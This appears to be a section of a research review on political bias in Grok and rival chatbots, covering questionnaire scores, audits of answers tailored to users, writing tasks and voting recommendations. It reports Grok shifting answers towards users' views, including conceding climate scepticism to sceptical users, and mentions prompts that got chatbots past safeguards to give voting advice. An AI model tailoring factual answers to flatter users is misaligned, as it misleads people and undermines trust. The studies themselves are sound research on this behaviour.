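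Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports the largest of these tests. Promptfoo makes software for evaluating AI models, and the article also demonstrates its product, so the company had an interest in a surprising result, but it published its data and code. It gave Grok 4 and three rivals 2,500 political statements, most of them machine-written, and told the models to take a definite stance in one sentence. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left).

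| Model | Average score | Share of "extreme" replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.745 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.718 | 57.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.655 | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.646 | 38.7% |

Grok was thus left of the scale's midpoint, about as far from it as Claude. When Promptfoo had each of the four models judge all the replies, Grok's average stayed between 0.628 and 0.685, so the result doesn't depend much on the judge. A different set of statements could give a different average.

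Grok and Claude reached their averages in different ways. Only 2.1% of Grok's replies were in the centre, compared with 16.1% of Claude's. Grok strongly agreed that corporate taxes should be lower, and also that companies should share their profits with workers. Like Ana's strong views in the earlier example, such answers cancel out in the average. Promptfoo's definition of "extreme" is broad, covering four of the seven points on the scale, and the ban on hedging must have raised the share of extreme answers. But the ban applied to all four models, and Grok still had the highest share.

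Two of Promptfoo's other conclusions are weaker. It cites Grok's average score on topics involving Musk's companies, which fell to 0.514, as evidence that Grok is unusually harsh on them. But a lower score means a more right-wing reply, not a more critical one, and right-wing replies might, if anything, be kinder to large companies. Promptfoo also suggests that the "politically incorrect" instruction may have made Grok take extreme positions in every direction. That instruction was probably absent from the test, because Promptfoo's published set-up sends the survey instruction through the API and includes no xAI system prompt.

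This last detail helps reconcile Promptfoo's findings with those of the Times. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the public bot's political instructions, and The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. ChatGPT and Gemini lean left in most tests, so the underlying model may well have been left of centre, with the instructions pushing the bot on X to the right.

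Brookings tested the app instead. Its researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's 16-question typology quiz, starting a new chat for each question and using the most frequent of three responses. They copied Rozado's 2024 wording and compared their results with his, so this is the closest thing to a repeated test of Grok over a longer period. Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably, and it had moved right. On Pew's quiz, however, it came out as an "establishment liberal". Rozado's 2024 study had classed Grok's fun mode as a "Democratic Mainstay", another category on the Democratic side, so the Pew results show no rightward move.

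One possible reason is that the two quizzes cover different topics. If Grok had moved right on the economy and left on abortion and discrimination, as the Times found, its result would depend on how many questions a quiz has on each topic. Another is that the Political Compass is a poor test. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compares it with a measure based on established survey design, finds that several models' positions depend on which test is used, and calls the Political Compass scientifically unsound.

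Grok's views remained mixed after the summer's prompts. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) examines a later version, Grok 4.1 Fast, and finds a mild liberal lean overall, with conservative answers on surveillance and national strength and liberal ones on criminal justice and economic systems. The study's LLM judges agreed with one another only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38), so the exact figures are uncertain. Like Promptfoo, the study attributes Grok's moderate average to strong positions on both sides that offset each other.

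## 2026: voting advice, writing tasks and the treatment of different users

Most tests up to 2025 asked Grok whether it agreed with political statements. People rarely use a chatbot that way. They chat for a while before politics comes up, ask for help with writing, or ask whom to vote for. In 2026 researchers began testing Grok on these tasks, and the results are harder to place on a left-right scale than the questionnaire scores were.

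### Different answers for liberals and conservatives

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tests whether chatbots treat users equally by keeping the question the same and changing the user. In the abortion scripts, a user chats for seven turns and reveals a randomly assigned view, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. Timoneda registered the plan in advance and ran each script 50 times on each of six chatbots, for a total of 7,500 conversations on five topics.

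Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first decided whether each reply took a position. If it did, they scored it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. The judges agreed 94% of the time, and Timoneda excluded the replies on which they disagreed.

When he tested Grok 4.3 in July 2026, it refused 85% of the time on abortion. Its remaining answers averaged about 0 for strong conservatives and about 4 for strong liberals, so conservatives tended to get their own view while liberals got a fairly centrist one. GPT-5.5 showed roughly the opposite pattern, averaging 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. It also took a position in 93% of its answers, so its users would have encountered the asymmetry far more often than Grok's users.

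Grok was able to agree with users. On a control question about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, it moved further towards the user's taste than any of the other five chatbots. When the same users then asked about gun control, which they had not mentioned before, Grok was also the only chatbot whose answers followed their views on abortion.

The estimate uses only 122 of Grok's abortion answers because Grok refused so often. The pattern remains after a standard correction for missing answers, but not under the worst-case assumption that every missing answer would have contradicted it.

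### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 compared

Timoneda had already run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, about a year after xAI released that version, and had kept the transcripts. He used GPT-5.5 as the only judge when comparing the two versions, so the figures for Grok 4.3 differ slightly from those above.

| User's view | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 4.7, 4.6 and 3.9 on successive answers |
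| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers only) | 0.83 |
| All users, refusals counted as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed a second time. It then answered 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate liberals. Its answers shifted towards the user's views for both liberals and conservatives, although the evidence for strong conservatives is thin. Grok 4.3 still shifted towards conservatives but no longer towards liberals, and it answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had.

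Most of the change was in the answers given to liberals, which no longer leaned liberal. Moderate conservatives got less conservative answers from the newer version than from the older one, but those answers still leaned conservative.

Timoneda writes that the change matches Musk's public statements, but that an outsider can't tell whether xAI intended it or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions. xAI released several versions between the two he compared, including Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, and the change could have come with any of them. Nobody can now collect the missing data for Grok 3, because xAI no longer offers it. The registered plan didn't include the February conversations, though he used the same script for both versions.

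### Counting refusals as neutral

In the last row of the table, the two averages are 0.38 points apart on a ten-point scale, and both are close to the middle. Two kinds of averaging produce this result and make the chatbot appear to have barely changed.

The first is the treatment of refusals. If a chatbot refuses a share r of the time and its other answers average m, then counting each refusal as 5 gives:

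average = 5r + m(1 − r)

Grok 4.3 refused to answer 85% of the time in the main study, and each refusal counted as a 5. If every remaining answer were 0, the most anti-abortion score possible, the average would be 5 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 4.25. If every remaining answer were 10, it would be 5.75. Timoneda had set 4 to 6 as the neutral range for abortion, so Grok would have landed inside it whatever its other answers were. The same is true of any chatbot that refuses at least 80% of the time.

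The second is averaging over users. Even without refusals, Grok 3's answers to liberals and conservatives partly cancel out when averaged. Ana's answers did the same in the earlier example, but Grok 3 gives the opposite views to different people.

Counting refusals has some merit, though. Most of what Timoneda calls refusal is declining to take sides, which is one of the things "neutral" can mean. A user who asked Grok 4.3 about abortion would usually have received a non-committal reply, and a study that dropped all such replies would make Grok seem more partisan than it is in everyday use. Because a single number can't show both the refusal rate and the content of the other answers, it seems best to report them separately, as Timoneda does.

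The distinction may also explain Grok's high neutrality score in a test by the company Vetto, a result that otherwise looks contradictory. Vetto tested chatbots on Brazil's 2026 election in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with another model playing the user, and a panel of four models judged them against 11 neutrality criteria. Grok 4.3 came first with 72%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 57% and GPT-5.5 with 34%. If scores depend mostly on not being drawn into taking sides, a version of Grok that usually declines to take sides should score well, and GPT-5.5, which nearly always gave an opinion on abortion, should score badly. Grok could still treat the two sides unequally in the minority of cases where it does take one. This is only a guess, because the subject and country also differed.

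### Climate change

Abortion has no agreed answer, but for climate change Timoneda set the target at 10, which represents the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. This part of the study is therefore more relevant to Musk's promise of truth-seeking than to neutrality.

Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.78 when the user had expressed strong scepticism. In most of its answers to sceptics, it accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. In 22% and 31% of its answers to the two groups of sceptics, it agreed with them that the warming is mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. The averages for GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each changed by less than 0.2 points between the strongest sceptics and the strongest believers. Google's Gemma declined to take a position in nearly half of its answers to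 sceptics but rarely moved away from the consensus when it did take one.

Accommodation explains only part of the drop from 9.64 to 6.78. Grok averaged 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the evidence, which is still well below the 9.64 it scored with no information about the user. Something about a longer conversation on the topic seems to have moved its answers away from the consensus, whatever the user's views. The gap between 8.35 and 6.78, about 1.6 points, is a better measure of how much its answers depended on those views.

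Each press for a direct answer moved Grok's score an average of 0.85 points closer to the consensus, so its first answers to sceptics were probably further from the consensus than the pooled figure suggests. Grok's willingness to agree with users also had limits. When Timoneda's scripts had a user express sympathy for Nazism, Grok condemned Nazism every time, and the other chatbots almost always did.

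### Writing about Swedish politics

People also use chatbots to write essays, speeches and posts. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested this use before Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election.

The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three popular Swedish voting guides, added ten of their own, and combined each of the 107 with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief, a speech or a social media caption. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made 24,717 prompts in Swedish for each of six models. One of the six was Grok 4.3, the version Timoneda had tested a few weeks earlier. Another model labelled each text from "only pro" to "only con", and the researchers converted these labels to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each proposal.

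For example, Grok's texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender were split. Eleven were only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and it refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position was:

(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83 on the same proposal.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across the 107 proposals. GPT stood out for writing balanced text, and Grok for its scores on migration, crime and gender. The largest gap between models was over requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. Grok was also more supportive of imprisoning children (+1.40 against +0.63) and of banning burqas and niqabs in public (+1.36 against +0.54).

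These gaps need careful interpretation, because Grok was more inclined than most models to argue for whatever the prompt proposed. Under the neutral version, there were 50 proposals out of 107 on which most of Grok's texts were purely supportive, compared with two for GPT. The "neutral" wording may have encouraged this, since one example is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The migration and crime proposals listed above are all conservative, so a model that argued for whatever its prompts proposed would look conservative on them.

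The gender proposals are better evidence because they point in opposite directions. Grok leaned against a third legal gender but was almost completely in favour of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+1.92, against an average of +0.79 for the other models). A tendency to agree with the prompt can't explain both answers. Grok was therefore probably more conservative than the other models, at least on gender. The migration and crime results fit that, though their size may be exaggerated.

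Bruinsma and colleagues then measured the average distance between each model's positions and those of each of the eight parties in parliament across the 97 proposals from the voting guides. All six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, the large centre-left party, but Grok was equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, at 1.49 points from each. Of the six models, Grok was the furthest from the Left Party and the closest to the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

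None of the differences in a model's distance to the various parties remained statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. This evidence is therefore too weak to justify describing Grok as a Social Democrat or a Moderate, though it doesn't prove that the models have no preference. The voting guides also never code a party as neutral, so a model that always wrote balanced text would still come out closest to the party with the mildest positions. The researchers had not yet finished checking the machine's labels against human ones.

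In June 2026 the Washington Post examined which side's arguments chatbots presented when asked about political issues. Grok still leaned left more often than not, and so did Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing network Gab, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases, which suggests that a company can get a chatbot to present both sides. Musk responded that Grok is balanced.

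### Whom to vote for

The most lopsided result of the year came from a test of voting advice. On 21 October 2026, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections, the research group Convovo, working with Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The researchers named the race in each prompt but not the candidates, and told the model to give a single name and not to hedge. They asked each model every question three times through its API, and both models could search the web.

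Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. They agreed in fewer than 10% of the races, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). A model that named the likely winner would have picked many candidates from both parties, so these results are hard to explain without a partisan lean in the models' choices.

In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) examined Convovo's published data and found that both headline percentages cover only the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. Out of 1,437 answers, Grok refused 375 times and GPT 313 times, despite the instruction not to. As a share of all answers, Grok named a Republican 66% of the time (952 answers) and GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time (1,082 answers). These shares are lower than the headline percentages, but Grok still named only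 86 Democrats.

The two models used different sources before answering. Grok used neutral reference sites such as Ballotpedia, but also a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, X in 41%, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok tended to look up the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. Grok was fairer in one respect, because it more often compared both candidates, while GPT sometimes researched only the Democrat.

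Convovo then switched off web search for 30 races. GPT still named the Democrat in 24, named a Republican in one and refused in five. Grok refused in 27 and named the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is largely fixed in the trained model, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. A larger follow-up without search, covering all 479 races, points the same way. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43. Convovo also gave the models the candidates' names and parties in that test, so the missing search may not be the only reason for the refusals.

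Parikh's explanation leaves open why Grok looked for a Christian voter guide. The cause could be Grok's training or its instructions. Convovo added no system prompt, but each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These might be political guidance or just directions for using the search tool.

OpenAI objected that a test through the API does not represent the experience of using ChatGPT, which it says it designed to be objective by default. Convovo's results partly support this objection, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the same question. According to Begeek, Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the apps' safeguards and produced similar recommendations. However, few voters are likely to try such prompts.

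The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) provides better evidence on ordinary use. It studied 160 Americans who asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote. Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation, so OpenAI's objection looks fair as far as open endorsements go. However, when ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was switched on, its answers moved slightly towards the user's own party. The study did not include Grok, so we don't know how often Grok's users get a recommendation in practice.

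It is also unclear how typical Grok's sources were. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced what five models searched for and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok cited the New York Times especially often. Most of Convovo's races were for the House of Representatives, and many of those get little national coverage. In such races a partisan voter guide may be one of the few pages that compare the candidates, so Grok's sources, and perhaps its recommendations, could depend a good deal on the race.

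*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (Stanford FSI, 2026) describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election. Researchers gave made-up voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, a result Musk presumably did not intend for Grok. The researchers traced this pattern to the sources the models could open.
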